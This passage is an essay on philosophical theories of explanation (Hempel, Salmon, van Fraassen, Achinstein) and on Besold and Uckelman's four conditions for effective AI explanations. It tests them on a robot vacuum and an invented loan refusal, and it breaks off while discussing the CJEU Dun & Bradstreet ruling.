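# When an AI system's output counts as an explanation to its user

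## What philosophers have required of an explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science that tries to give people a usable account of why an AI system did what it did. A credit-scoring program may print "income too low" beneath a refusal, an image classifier may highlight the part of an X-ray that most influenced its diagnosis, and a chatbot may follow its answer with a paragraph of reasons. Engineers tend to call all of these explanations. Whether they are is partly a philosophical question, because an account can be accurate without helping the reader understand the output, and it can fully satisfy the reader even when it is wrong.

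Philosophers of science have argued over what an explanation is since the 1940s, mostly with physics and medicine in mind, and much of their vocabulary also applies to machines. The *explanandum* is the thing to be explained, such as a refusal. The *explanans* is whatever someone offers to explain it. The *user* is whoever receives the output, whether they operate the machine, ride in it or live with its decision. An output must meet a *necessary condition* to be an explanation, though meeting it may not be enough. Meeting a *sufficient condition* is enough by itself. Most of the famous counterexamples dispute either that a condition is necessary or that it is sufficient.

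### A robot stops at a rug

The theories conflict even in a simple household case. A robot vacuum cleaner crosses a living room, reaches a dark rug and stops. A drop sensor on its underside shines infrared light at the floor and measures how much comes back. The controller (the chip that runs the motors) stops the wheels whenever the reading falls below a set level, as it does at the top of a staircase, where almost no light comes back. The dark rug absorbs most of the light, so the reading falls below that level there too. The robot's *percept*, meaning what the system represents as present in its surroundings based on its sensor data, is an edge, although only a rug is there.

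Suppose the owner asks why the robot stopped and gets four answers. The app displays "Edge detected". A neighbour says the rug is too thick for the wheels. According to the manual, the robot stops to avoid falling down the stairs. A technician says the rug's dark pile reflects too little infrared light, and the robot halts whenever the reflection drops below a set level.

Her question mixes several things that philosophers distinguish. The *cause* of the stop is the drop in reflected light. A *reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. The designers' reason was to prevent falls, and the robot has that reason only in the sense that they built it in. A *justification* shows that the stop was the right thing to do. A fall would wreck the robot and an unswept rug does little harm, so stopping when there might be a ledge is good policy, even when the sensor is wrong.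 An *explanation* tells somebody why the robot stopped, and may cite a cause or a reason.

In ordinary English, explaining a decision can mean justifying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* mentions this usage but sets it aside, because the classic theories aimed only to account for why things happen. The distinction matters particularly in lending, because a bank can give a good justification for refusing a loan without telling the applicant what caused the refusal.

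The robot's rule fits on one line, and anyone with the source code can find it. If we replace the drop sensor with a camera and a neural network trained on thousands of photographs of floors and staircases, the robot has perhaps millions of numbers instead of that rule, which the training procedure adjusted until the outputs were mostly right. A great many of these numbers contribute to the output for any one photograph, and few if any stand for something a person would name, such as "dark" or "stair". Such a model is opaque in the sense that an engineer can print out every number and still be unable to tell from them why it counted this rug as a drop.

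Because of this opacity, people who build explanation tools need a few more terms. An output is *faithful* if it reports what produced the decision, and *plausible* if a person finds it convincing. "Edge detected" is faithful, since the controller did run the part of its program that deals with edges, but an owner standing on a flat floor may well not believe it. The neighbour's remark is plausible but has nothing to do with what happened. A *post-hoc explanation* comes after the decision, from a different method from the one that made it. For example, a second program might compare photographs of every place where the camera-guided robot has stopped and conclude that dark floors make it stop. The conclusion may be right, but the program uses only the photographs, so somebody still has to check the conclusion against the network.

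### Deduction from laws

The modern debate starts with Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, who introduced the words explanandum and explanans in a rather narrow sense. For them both consist of sentences. The explanandum is the sentence that describes the phenomenon (they insist that it is not the phenomenon itself), and the explanans contains sentences of two kinds: statements of particular conditions, C₁ to Cₖ, and statements of general laws, L₁ to Lᵣ. An explanation is an argument that runs from these to the explanandum, E:

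C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (antecedent conditions)
L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ (general laws)
therefore E

Under the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"), an explanation deduces what happened from laws and particular facts. Hempel and Oppenheim illustrate this with a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury column dips and then climbs. The glass warms first and expands, which makes more room for the mercury. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does. The dip and the climb both follow logically from a full enough statement of the laws of thermal expansion and the facts about this thermometer.

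They laid down four conditions of adequacy:

- **R1.** The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans.
- **R2.** The explanans must contain general laws, and the derivation must actually need them.
- **R3.** The explanans must have empirical content, so that experiment or observation could test it.
- **R4.** The sentences in the explanans must be true.

In "Studies in the Logic of Explanation", Hempel and Oppenheim acknowledge that R3, which requires the explanans to have empirical content, already follows from R1, which requires the explanans to entail the explanandum, given that the explanandum describes something observable. R4 requires the explanans to be true. They considered requiring only that the evidence strongly support it, but then an account well supported in one century and undermined by new evidence in the next would have been a correct explanation for a while and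 then stopped being one. They thought it better to say that it had never been a correct explanation. Like knowledge and unlike belief, explanation in their sense is therefore *factive*, meaning that what is stated must be true.

Hempel and Oppenheim hold that an explanation is not fully adequate unless the same argument could have predicted the event beforehand. They accept that "The car overturned because a tyre blew out at speed" is incomplete by this standard, since plenty of cars with burst tyres stay upright. They understand causes only in terms of laws, so to say that certain conditions caused an event is to say that events of that kind always follow conditions of that kind. None of these requirements refers to the person who hears the explanation.

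Of the owner's four answers, the technician's comes closest. If, to use invented figures, the rug returns 4 per cent of the light, the set level is 10 per cent, and the controller halts the wheels whenever the reading is below that level, it follows that the wheels halt. But the manufacturer's stopping rule may not count as a law, since it holds only for one product line and only while the battery lasts. Mendel's law of segregation raises much the same problem in biology, because it has known exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an ongoing disagreement between philosophers who call such generalisations laws anyway and those who conclude that explanations can do without laws. The other three answers do worse. The neighbour's is false, so it fails R4. The manual's fails R1, because a robot designed to avoid falls could equally have turned round. "Edge detected" is false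 if it describes the room and, though true of the controller, is incomplete until someone adds what the controller does in that state.

The best-known counterexample is a flagpole. Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980), a book on what scientific theories are for, supplies convenient figures: the pole is 100 feet high and its shadow 75 feet long, which puts the sun about 53 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so with pole height h, shadow length s and solar angle θ,

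s = h / tan θ.

We can deduce the length of the shadow from the height of the pole and the angle of the sun, and this seems a perfectly good explanation of the shadow. But we can also rearrange the equation as h = s × tan θ and deduce the height from the shadow, which meets R1 to R4 just as well. Nobody thinks the pole is 100 feet high *because* its shadow is 75 feet long. We might use the shadow to find out the height, but that gives us a reason to believe the pole is that high, not an account of why it is. Explanation has a direction that deduction often lacks, and Robert Nozick later made this asymmetry part of his own explanation relation. The same problem arises with the robot. If only a dark surface can halt it on level ground, we can deduce that the rug is dark from the fact that the robot halted there, but the halt obviously doesn't explain the rug's colour.

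So the four conditions are not jointly sufficient, and another case from the literature shows this more clearly. John Jones takes birth control pills, and no man who takes them becomes pregnant, so Jones does not become pregnant. The premises are true and the argument is valid, but the pills do not explain why Jones does not become pregnant.

Philosophers have also doubted that Hempel's conditions are necessary. Michael Scriven's example was a knee that hits a desk and tips over an inkwell. "My knee hit the desk" explains the mess, and it contains no law. Hempel answered that anyone who says the knee caused the mess implicitly asserts a law. A harder case for him is paresis, a disease that strikes only people with untreated syphilis, and only a small proportion of those. Hempel had extended his theory to statistical laws, but only if they make the outcome highly probable. Untreated syphilis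 does not make paresis probable, yet a doctor would readily cite it as the explanation. A robot that stopped at the rug one time in twenty would raise the same difficulty.

Hempel replied that direction and relevance are practical matters, about which explanations people find useful, and that philosophical analysis need not settle them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* calls this reply coherent but says that almost nobody after him thought it adequate.

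### Salmon's causes

Wesley Salmon gave the obvious diagnosis of the flagpole example, that the pole causes the shadow and not the other way around. It was harder to say what causation is without already relying on the concept.

Salmon first tried to define explanation by statistical relevance. A factor C is relevant to an outcome B in a population A if it changes the probability of B, that is, if P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A). Among men, the probability of pregnancy is zero with or without birth control pills, so the pills are irrelevant. A relevant factor need not make the outcome probable, so syphilis can help explain paresis even though few people with syphilis develop it. But different causal structures can produce the same statistical pattern. If Y causes both X and Z, the three are related statistically just as they are when X causes Y and Y causes Z. By 1984 Salmon had given up on a purely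 statistical account and turned to physical processes.

In Salmon's later theory, a *causal process* is one that can transmit a mark. A baseball scuffed in flight, for example, stays scuffed as it travels on. A moving shadow is a *pseudo-process*, because a distortion made by holding up a hand disappears when the hand is removed. A *causal interaction* occurs when two processes cross and both are changed afterwards, as when two cars collide. Explaining an event means tracing the processes and interactions that led to it and those that make it up. Salmon's survey *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* sorts theories of explanation into three kinds. In modal theories, an explanation shows that the event had to happen; in epistemic theories, such as Hempel's, it shows that the event was to be expected; and in ontic theories, such as Salmon's own, it fits the event into the causal structure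 of the world.

Salmon also argued against using prediction as the measure of understanding. A being that knew every law and every initial condition could predict everything without error. On Salmon's view, it would still lack scientific understanding, because it could not tell what causes an event from what merely accompanies it. If he is right, a team that can rerun a neural network and reproduce every output exactly does not yet understand why the network rejected a loan application.

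In the robot's case, the causal process begins when the sensor emits infrared light. The rug absorbs most of it, and the weak reflection reaches the receiver and leads the controller to stop the motors. The technician's answer therefore counts as an explanation, whether or not the stopping rule is a law. Even "the rug set off the drop sensor" would count, much like Scriven's example of the knee. The neighbour's answer fails because it cites a process that never took place. The fall down the stairs in the manual's answer never took place either, but the designers did worry about falls, and that worry is part of the machine's history. This account requires an explanation to be true and to cite causes, but it still makes no reference to the hearer.

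That absence is the greatest weakness of Salmon's account. The causal history of any event is enormous, and physics doesn't determine which part of it explains the event. Van Fraassen gives the example of the Irish elk's extinction. Slightly faster legs or a different distribution of food might have saved the species, so the elk's speed and food supply are also causally relevant, yet biologists explain the extinction by the huge antlers that sexual selection favoured. He also borrows an example from Norwood Russell Hanson about a death on the road. The physician attributes it to haemorrhage, the barrister to the driver's negligence, the carriage-builder to a faulty brake block and the town planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. Each is right, but their answers can't simply be added together, because each holds fixed what another lets vary. The planner, for example, takes the brakes as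 given and asks about the shrubbery. All four do seem to be describing parts of one causal network, as a defender of Salmon could reply, but a user has asked for one part, and the theory provides no way to choose it.

### Van Fraassen on why-questions

Van Fraassen concluded that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that judging whether something explains requires knowing the question. He writes a why-question as a triple, Q = ⟨Pₖ, X, R⟩. Pₖ is the *topic*, the proposition the questioner wants a reason for. X is the *contrast class*, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. R is the *relevance relation*, which determines what sort of thing may count as a reason, such as the events leading up to the topic, the standing conditions behind it, or the function it serves.

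Whether an answer explains something can depend on the contrast class, the alternatives being considered. "He was hungry" explains why Adam ate the apple rather than hand it back to Eve, but not why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* calls the alternatives that did not come true "foils". Contrasts also help with the paresis puzzle. When a mother asks why her eldest son has the disease and his brothers do not, the doctor can tell her that he had untreated syphilis. But there is no answer if she asks why he has it and the other members of his club do not, when all of them have had untreated syphilis.

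A direct answer has the form "Pₖ, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It claims that the topic is true, that the foils are false and that A is true. On van Fraassen's reading, the word "because" adds only that A stands in the relation R to the topic and its contrast class. The questioner then evaluates the answer using a body K of accepted theory and information, which the context supplies. The questioner considers how probable K makes A, how strongly A favours the topic over its foils, and whether a better answer is available. An answer can favour the topic even while making it less probable. In one of van Fraassen's examples, the topic begins as one of ten equal front-runners, each with a probability of 0.099. The answer lowers the topic's probability to 0.090 but lowers each rival's to about 0.001, so the topic stands out far more clearly.

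On van Fraassen's account, an explanation need not cite a cause, because the relevance relation R need not be causal. The background theory can also be false, although the speaker still asserts the particular fact cited as A to be true. van Fraassen points out that people readily say Newton explained the tides, even though physicists no longer hold his theory to be correct. Whether a model that everyone knows to be false can explain anything remains in dispute. The hearer is essential, because her interests help to fix the contrast class X and the relation R, and the background K depends on what she and the speaker accept.

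In the rug case, the right answer depends on what the owner is asking. If she means "why stop here rather than drive on?", the technician's answer is right. If she means "why this rug and not the cream one in the hall?", the dark pile is enough of an answer. If she means "why did it stop dead rather than turn round?", neither the pile nor the percept of an edge helps her, since a robot that turned at edges would have had the same percept. She needs to hear how the designers programmed the response. If she is asking what the stopping is *for*, she wants the manual's answer, which failed under Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions. Woodward and Ross (2021), in *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, suggest reserving the term "thoroughgoing" pragmatism for theories whose contextual element remains even after the context is made explicit. A contrast class can be written down, so this dependence on context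 seems fairly mild.

The relevance relation, R, is less restricted. Van Fraassen lets it admit even witches' spells as the right *sort* of answer to why a metal conductor warped, because he evaluates the answer's quality later. Philip Kitcher and Salmon objected in 1987 that he has no adequate way to restrict R. If the owner follows astrology and R is astrological influence, "Mercury was in retrograde" becomes a direct answer to why her robot stopped, provided it was true that day.

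Van Fraassen has two replies. The first is that a factor is explanatorily relevant only if it is scientifically relevant, but he says this elsewhere in the chapter and leaves it out of the formal definition. The second is that the grading should help, since the position of Mercury doesn't change the odds of a robot stopping. But those odds depend on K, and may change if K includes astrology. He admits that he is less confident in this part of the theory, and that neither he nor his predecessors can say much about which part of K to use. The neighbour's answer raises a more ordinary version of the worry. To an owner who has never heard of drop sensors, "too thick for the wheels" is quite probable and strongly favours stopping over driving on, so she could not tell from her grading that it is false.

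Van Fraassen's answer to the flagpole has divided readers in much the same way. He tells a story in which a French chevalier builds a tower tall enough that, at every sunset, its shadow will cover the terrace where he first declared his love to a maid he later killed. In this story, the length of the shadow supposedly explains the height of the tower. Kitcher and Salmon seem to have accepted that people would take the odd explanation in this context, but denied that the story solves the general problem of direction. That seems fair, because the chevalier's wish for a long shadow, rather than the shadow itself, explains the tower, and he had that wish before he built it.

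### Achinstein and the act of explaining

In van Fraassen's theory, the hearer brings a question and a stock of beliefs, but whether she comes to understand anything is not part of what makes something an explanation. Peter Achinstein's *The Nature of Explanation* (1983) instead begins with the act of one person explaining something to another, and holds that one cannot say what an explanation is without referring to that act. Philosophers call the theory *illocutionary*, the term for what a speaker does in saying something, such as promising or warning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory holds that a person explains a matter by uttering something only if she intends the utterance to make the matter understandable by getting the hearer to know that it is a correct answer to the question.

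An explanation can answer any question, including who, what and when. The questioner sets what Achinstein calls instructions for the answer, often without stating them. Someone who asks why the power has gone off wants it back on, so Maxwell's equations don't answer the question, though they govern the current. The answer must also have some content for the person who gets it. To most people, 186,000 miles per second is just a very large number, but they can picture light circling the Earth seven and a half times in a second. Similarly, a line in the robot's log reading "front-left reflectance 4" has no content for the owner, though it does for the technician.

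Here again, an explanation need not cite a cause. The speaker must intend to produce understanding in the hearer. Understanding involves knowledge, and only truths can be known, but the condition concerns what the speaker *intends*, so a false answer can still meet it. If the neighbour sincerely believes that the rug is too thick, he may well be explaining, only incorrectly. If he made it up to end the conversation, he isn't explaining, even though the words are the same. The technician's answer easily meets the condition, provided he pitches it so that the owner can follow. The manual's answer meets it if her instructions were to find out what the stopping is for, but not if she wanted to know how to get the rug clean.

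The most serious objection to Achinstein in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that he provides no way to tell acts of explaining that are likely to produce knowledge from those that may produce only beliefs. The encyclopedia suggests that he may have described the process of explaining, whereas the other theories analysed its logic. The difficulty is greater for a machine, because "Edge detected" is the output of a device that intends nothing. If anyone performs an act of explaining, it is the people who wrote the message, and they wrote it long beforehand for every buyer. The condition also concerns only the speaker, so it could be met even if the owner reads the message on her phone and understands nothing.

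A technician explaining to an owner why her robot stopped could see that she was confused and try again. He could ask why she wanted to know, and leave out the infrared light if it wasn't helping. The robot can display only one line of text, and if it used a camera and a neural network instead of a drop sensor, its makers might not know what that line should say. Hempel, Oppenheim and Salmon describe what a correct explanation must contain, and van Fraassen would first ask for the owner's foils, the alternatives she has in mind when she asks why the robot stopped. That still leaves the question of what the message must do for her when the full explanation is a page of circuit physics or a few million numbers. It must also be settled how close to the truth the message has to be, how much of it she must be able to use the next time the robot stops, and whether it matters that she feels she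 can stop asking.

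## Four conditions proposed in 2018, tested on a refused loan

*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018), a working draft by a computer scientist and a philosopher on automated decisions, proposes answers to these practical questions. It begins with a bank customer whose loan application the bank's computer has refused. If the bank tells her that the algorithm returned a "no", it has given her a reason for the refusal but, in Besold and Uckelman's view, not an explanation. They compare this to telling a child "Because I said so" when he asks why he can't have a second piece of candy. Both replies appeal to authority without showing how the decision was made.

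An engineer might know every principle the system follows, predict all its outputs and still have nothing useful to tell the customer. Besold and Uckelman call this the explanatory gap. It opens after the system has decided, when somebody has to tell a person the result, so a better decision procedure would not close it. They think the standard philosophical theories of explanation can't close it either, because those theories treat explanation as a relation between parts of the world that holds or fails regardless of who is asking.

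### The case against Nozick's relation

Their example of such a theory is a chapter in which Robert Nozick asks why there is something rather than nothing. Nozick assumes a relation E, "correctly explains", and gives it three properties. For any X, Y and Z:

- E is irreflexive: X never explains X.
- E is asymmetric: if X explains Y, then Y does not explain X.
- E is transitive: if X explains Y and Y explains Z, then X explains Z.

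E orders truths much as the relation "is an ancestor of" orders people, since that relation has the same properties. Mathematicians call a relation with these properties a strict partial order. It is "partial" because many pairs of truths, like many pairs of people, are not related in this way. The order includes explanations that nobody has found yet.

Besold and Uckelman complain that Nozick simply asserts all this. He doesn't say what E relates, whether facts, objects, propositions or something else, and he doesn't argue for any of the three properties. They then try to cast doubt on each one. (They expect somebody to accuse them of begging the question, and answer that nobody can beg the question against an argument that isn't there.)

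Besold and Uckelman cite brute facts against irreflexivity, since they take brute facts to be their own explanations. This is a weak objection to Nozick, because most philosophers would say that a brute fact has no explanation. They cite two principles of set theory against asymmetry. The Axiom of Choice lets us pick one member from every set in any collection of non-empty sets, and Zorn's Lemma guarantees a maximal element in certain ordered sets. Given the other usual axioms, each implies the other. Besold and Uckelman think that either can explain the other, and that the direction depends partly on which one a person learned first. But the flagpole example showed that we can often deduce in both directions where we can explain in only one. And even if the direction depends on the person, it may run only one way for each person, so Nozick could keep asymmetry by adding the person to his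 relation. He would then be conceding their main point, that explanation depends on context.

They argue against transitivity by saying that it would be easy to construct a chain in which each item explains the next but the first does not explain the last, though they don't construct one. Suppose a late frost kills the blossom in an orchard. The grower loses his crop and lays off a packer, who lives on her credit card for the winter. In spring, the bank refuses her a loan because of her card balance. Each step explains the next, but "there was a frost" would be a very odd answer if she asked the bank why it refused her. A defender of Nozick can reply that the frost does explain the refusal, though only remotely, and is merely unhelpful to mention.

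So the real disagreement is over whether an unhelpful answer can still be an explanation. Besold and Uckelman come closest to addressing this in their last objection, that explanations can't be distinguished from reasons on Nozick's account. A refusal may have many true reasons, and E gives the bank no guidance on which one to tell the customer. This hardly refutes Nozick, who wasn't trying to give that guidance, but it is a good reason for a bank to look for a different account of explanation.

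### Why is that car red?

Besold and Uckelman make their positive case with an everyday question, "Why is that car red?" They give five answers, and supply a setting that suits each:

1. In a physics class watching the traffic: it reflects light with wavelengths of roughly 625 to 740 nanometres.
2. Among police who were looking for a blue car and have found it, now red: someone painted it red.
3. In a workshop that is turning red cars blue: no one painted it blue.
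4. At a dealer selling a red version of a model that is usually blue: red is the owner's favourite colour.
5. In a chat about the new car of someone who usually prefers other colours: the dealer had only red ones left.

All five could be true of the same car, and each is a plausible reason for its being red. Which of them explains its colour depends on what the asker believes and knows, why she asks this question rather than another, and what she hopes to do with the answer. Besold and Uckelman call this the *epistemic dimension* of explanation. Van Fraassen's contrast classes would cover much of it (the police want to know why the car is red rather than blue), but his formal account doesn't include what the asker hopes to do with the answer.

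From this they draw three requirements for what they call a practical explanation. The reason must be relevant to the purpose of the question, it must enable the hearer to act in a more informed way, and it must at least approximate the truth, though it need not be true.

An answer must be relevant in kind as well as in subject. Someone who wants to know what a thing is for will not be satisfied with an account of how it works. Besold and Uckelman link explanation to action through the phrase "explanatory power". They argue that when scientists say one theory has more explanatory power than another, the scientists mean that it lets them do more: explain further phenomena, make new predictions and understand more than before. If the asker has no concept of wavelengths, the physics answer does not help her do any of these things, so it explains nothing to her, although it may explain the colour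 well to someone else.

This argument relies heavily on the word "power". A theory's power to explain is not obviously the same as a person's power to act. Somebody who learns why the dinosaurs died out has surely received an explanation, even though she can do nothing about their extinction. Besold and Uckelman can answer that their list of things a theory lets us do includes understanding more. That answer covers the dinosaur example, but it makes the condition much easier to meet. The stronger version, which requires an explanation to help someone act, seems right for a refused applicant because she usually wants to do something about the refusal.

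Besold and Uckelman reject strict truth as a condition because of the history of atomic models. In the twentieth century physicists replaced Thomson's model with Rutherford's, Rutherford's with Bohr's, and so on up to wave mechanics, and historians of science describe each as having more explanatory power than the last. If only true theories explain, Besold and Uckelman argue, the earlier models explained nothing and it makes no sense to talk of increasing power. Hempel and Oppenheim would have said that physicists only thought they had explanations. A less strict realist could say that Rutherford's model explained what it did through the part it got right, the small dense nucleus. This second reply seems to me close to Besold and Uckelman's own position, since they ask for an approximation of the truth and explicitly set aside how close it must be.

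### From three marks to four conditions

The three marks apply to any explanation, including one that a neighbour gives over a fence. For AI systems Besold and Uckelman combine them with what computer scientists had already asked for, and arrive at four conditions. An output is an "effective explanation" for its user if it has:

- *communicative effectiveness*: the user can understand the output and its consequences well enough to adapt her dealings with the system in a beneficial way;
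- *accuracy sufficiency*: the output is accurate enough, though not perfectly accurate, for the system, the user and the context;
- *truth sufficiency*: the output is truthful enough, though not perfectly truthful;
- *epistemic satisfaction*: the user has the impression that her search for an explanation has succeeded.

They call each condition necessary and the four together sufficient. (In their conclusion they are more modest, and put the four up for discussion as "candidate desiderata".)

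Communicative effectiveness is based on the power to act, and its wording follows Donald Michie, who in 1988 reserved his highest grade of machine learning for systems that improve their users' performance. Accuracy sufficiency comes from work on decision trees by Marko Bohanec and Ivan Bratko, who found that a simple, fairly accurate definition of a concept may be more useful than a complete one that nobody can follow. Truth sufficiency is the same as the third mark. Epistemic satisfaction develops the idea of "epistemic longing", a phrase Besold and Uckelman use throughout for the wish to know more than one currently does.

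Relevance is no longer a separate condition, presumably because an irrelevant answer would either leave the user unable to act better, failing communicative effectiveness, or leave them still asking, failing epistemic satisfaction. That is mostly right, but a user may not notice that an answer is irrelevant.

The four conditions also leave out a stricter requirement. In a paper from the same year, which Besold and Uckelman quote, Doran, Schulz and Besold required any definition of explanation to include "a line of reasoning that explains the decision-making process of a model", in terms of input features that people can understand. They distinguish three kinds of system. In an opaque system, the user can't see how the input leads to the output. In an interpretable system, a user with enough expertise can study the mathematics. A comprehensible system produces symbols along with its output,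 such as the words "card balance" beside a refusal, but its inner workings may still be hidden. Those words help the customer, but without a line of reasoning she still has to work out for herself how her card balance led to the refusal.

It is sensible to want an explanation to contain reasoning that explains, but as a definition this is circular. The four conditions avoid the circularity by describing what the output does for the user. However, none of them requires reasoning, so an output could meet all four without giving any steps between the input and the decision.

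### Five replies to the applicant

Besold and Uckelman don't apply their finished conditions to the loan. To do so we need some details, and the following figures are invented. An applicant earns €2,100 a month and owes €2,700 on a credit card with a limit of €3,000. The bank's file also shows that she missed one payment, in March. That entry is a mistake: she paid on time, and the electricity company recorded it wrongly. The bank's program computes a score,

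S = 30 × min(y / 2000, 1) + 40 × (1 − b / c) + (30 − 10m),

where y is her monthly income, b the card balance, c the card's limit and m the number of missed payments on file. The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 60. She gets the full 30 points for income, 4 for the card and 20 for her payment record, which makes 54, so the bank refuses.

Either of two changes would have got her the loan. A card balance of €2,250 would have earned her 10 points instead of 4, bringing her score to exactly 60. A clean payment record would have brought it to 64.

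Besold and Uckelman barely say how accuracy differs from truth, which we need to know before we can judge a reply on each. They allow the bank to give up some accuracy to make a reply easier to follow, and then allow "a similar trade-off" for truth in almost the same terms. Their one separate example for truth is a doctor who spares a patient worrying and irrelevant details. But a doctor who leaves out details hasn't said anything false, so the example is about completeness. They also describe accuracy as relative to the explanans, but that is the explanation itself, so they probably meant the explanandum, the thing being explained.

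One way to keep both conditions is to let accuracy concern the system and truth concern the rest of the world. A reply is then accurate, or faithful, if it reports closely enough what produced the decision, and truthful if what it says about the applicant is close enough to the facts. This is a reconstruction, but a footnote by Besold and Uckelman gives it some support. They remark that people are good at rationalising their decisions afterwards, and that we generally don't count these rationalisations as adequate explanations. A rationalisation can consist entirely of true statements, but it is inadequate because it doesn't report how the person decided.

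The verdicts below use that reading and are the author's own. Besold and Uckelman discuss only the first reply, which they reject before stating the four conditions.

| Reply | Communicative effectiveness | Accuracy sufficiency | Truth sufficiency | Epistemic satisfaction | Effective explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The algorithm returned a no." | Fails: she can do nothing with it | Meets it, trivially | Meets it, trivially | Fails | No |
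| The formula, with the figures from her file | Fails for many applicants, not for an accountant | Meets it | Meets it | Fails for many applicants | For some applicants |
| "You have no savings." | Fails: saving would not raise her score | Fails: the program ignores savings | Meets it | Meets it, probably | No |
| "You missed a payment in March." | Meets it: she can dispute the entry | Meets it: the entry cost her the loan | Fails: she paid | Fails: she will ask where this came from | No |
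| "Our file shows a missed payment in March, and you owe €2,700 on your card. Without that entry, or with a balance of €2,250 or less, we would have lent you the money." | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it, probably | Yes, probably |

The reply about savings is the dangerous one because it is true, sounds like something a bank would care about, and may satisfy her. If she then saves €50 a month instead of paying off the card, the program will refuse her again. Only the accuracy condition describes what is wrong with the reply itself. The reply fails on communicative effectiveness as a result, and she and the clerk may not find that out for months.

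The reply about March is harder to judge because it is false, and so isn't an explanation under these conditions, but it is one of the most useful things the bank could tell her. She can prove she paid, and a corrected file would get her the loan. The bank could make the reply true by beginning it with "Our file shows". Any system can do the same. For example, a robot vacuum that wrongly reports an edge could report a low sensor reading instead. Truth sufficiency is therefore fairly easy to meet for a system that reports only its own data, though the applicant is better off knowing that the claim comes from a file and that files can be wrong.

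The fifth reply gives two explanations of one refusal. Besold and Uckelman accept this. Unlike the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, they don't require an account of how several explanations of one event fit together, and with the red car it would be strange to ask how the owner's taste is related to wavelengths. In the loan case we have such an account, because both explanations come from the same formula. It matters that she hears both, because a bank that mentioned only the card would be telling her to find €450 when a phone call to the electricity company would have been enough.

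A clerk who had never seen the formula might give the fifth reply by luck. The reply would still meet all four conditions, so Besold and Uckelman would count it as an effective explanation. They judge an output by its content and its effect on the user. By the same standard, a post-hoc explanation can qualify, provided it is accurate.

### Where the proposal is weak

Besold and Uckelman apply their conditions inconsistently when they discuss thunder. Some people have explained thunder as Zeus throwing his thunderbolt, Thor hitting an anvil or the Chinese god Leigong beating a drum. Besold and Uckelman say that in the right setting these stories are relevant, satisfy the hearer and let her act in a more informed way, since she can now consider a sacrifice to appease the god. But because the stories fall well short of approximating the truth, they call them "not very good explanations". A few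 paragraphs earlier, they made approximate truth *necessary* for a reason to count as an explanation, and by that condition the stories aren't explanations at all.

Besold and Uckelman could resolve this by applying the necessary condition strictly and saying that the stories are not explanations. Or they could keep a loose sense of "explanation" that includes the thunder gods, and apply the four conditions only to *effective* explanations. The second option fits their text better, because they say they can still tell good explanations from bad even if anything can count as an explanation in the right context. But the four conditions would then determine only whether an output is an effective explanation, not whether it is an explanation at all.

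The sacrifice is also a strange example of acting in a more informed way, because it does nothing about the thunder. The later wording is an improvement because communicative effectiveness requires the user to change her behaviour in a *beneficial* way. The explanation that appeals to the gods therefore fails this condition too, and so does the reply about savings.

Epistemic satisfaction raises the question of whether the bank has failed to explain its decision if the applicant reads the fifth reply, checks the arithmetic, understands it completely and is still dissatisfied. She may think a card balance isn't evidence of character, or suspect that the bank dislikes people from her part of town. Besold and Uckelman can say that the condition concerns her search for an explanation and not her opinion of the decision, so she may be furious and still have stopped asking why. That answers the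 complaint about character but not the suspicion, because a suspicious applicant is still looking for the explanation, and as long as she keeps looking, nothing the bank says can count as an explanation. They also blur this distinction early on, when they write that people subject to automated decisions need to accept bad outcomes on a personal level as well as understand them.

Their position is also awkward because they report, without disagreeing, that Doran, Schulz and Besold rejected trust and confidence as requirements because these are subjective and depend on a user's attitudes, past experience and culture. The impression that a search is over seems just as subjective. I think epistemic satisfaction describes what a good explanation usually achieves, but I doubt that it is necessary. Including it among the four conditions at least wouldn't let a bank pass off smooth but empty replies,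 meant to please applicants, as explanations, because those replies would fail the other three.

Since what a person knows is private, Besold and Uckelman conclude that no one can determine whether something is an explanation for someone else, and that no single answer will be explanatory for everybody. The second claim is plausible. The formula works for an accountant but not for her brother, so a bank should have more than one reply ready and let people ask again. The first claim is too strong. Communicative effectiveness is partly a matter of what people do, which we can observe, so engineers can test explanations on users and we can fill in a table like the one above. A bank could give half of its refused applicants the fifth reply and half the formula, then count how many in each group later correct their files or reduce their balances. That would show which reply works better for people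 in general, though not what any one of them has understood.

Finally, Nozick is an odd choice to represent the whole realist tradition. He stipulates his relation in a chapter about something else, and he says much less about explanation than Hempel, van Fraassen or Achinstein, none of whom Besold and Uckelman cite. They do borrow a general definition of realism from the philosopher Neil Campbell, under which an explanation succeeds only if a genuine relation holds between the events. That definition would cover Salmon's causal theory, but not the theories of van Fraassen, who had tied explanation to context nearly forty years earlier, or Achinstein, who had tied it to understanding.

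Still, Besold and Uckelman's proposal adds something to both. They ask what the output does for the person who receives it, so a machine can meet their conditions without the intentions that Achinstein requires of a speaker. That change seems right if the word "explanation" is to apply to machines.

### The same refusal under European law

The Court of Justice of the European Union judged a real refusal of this kind in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she could not be relied on to pay. The firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that referred the case, it also gave her a score that indicated very good credit standing.

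This reply is very poor by the four conditions. It gave her nothing to act on, it seems to have described a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal, and it must have made her more puzzled. An Austrian court ruled against the firm in 2019, but the Vienna city authorities, who had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had already told her enough. When CK challenged this, the Vienna court appointed an expert. The expert thought CK should receive the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value the firm gave her for each factor and the intervals within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores under the same rule for the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

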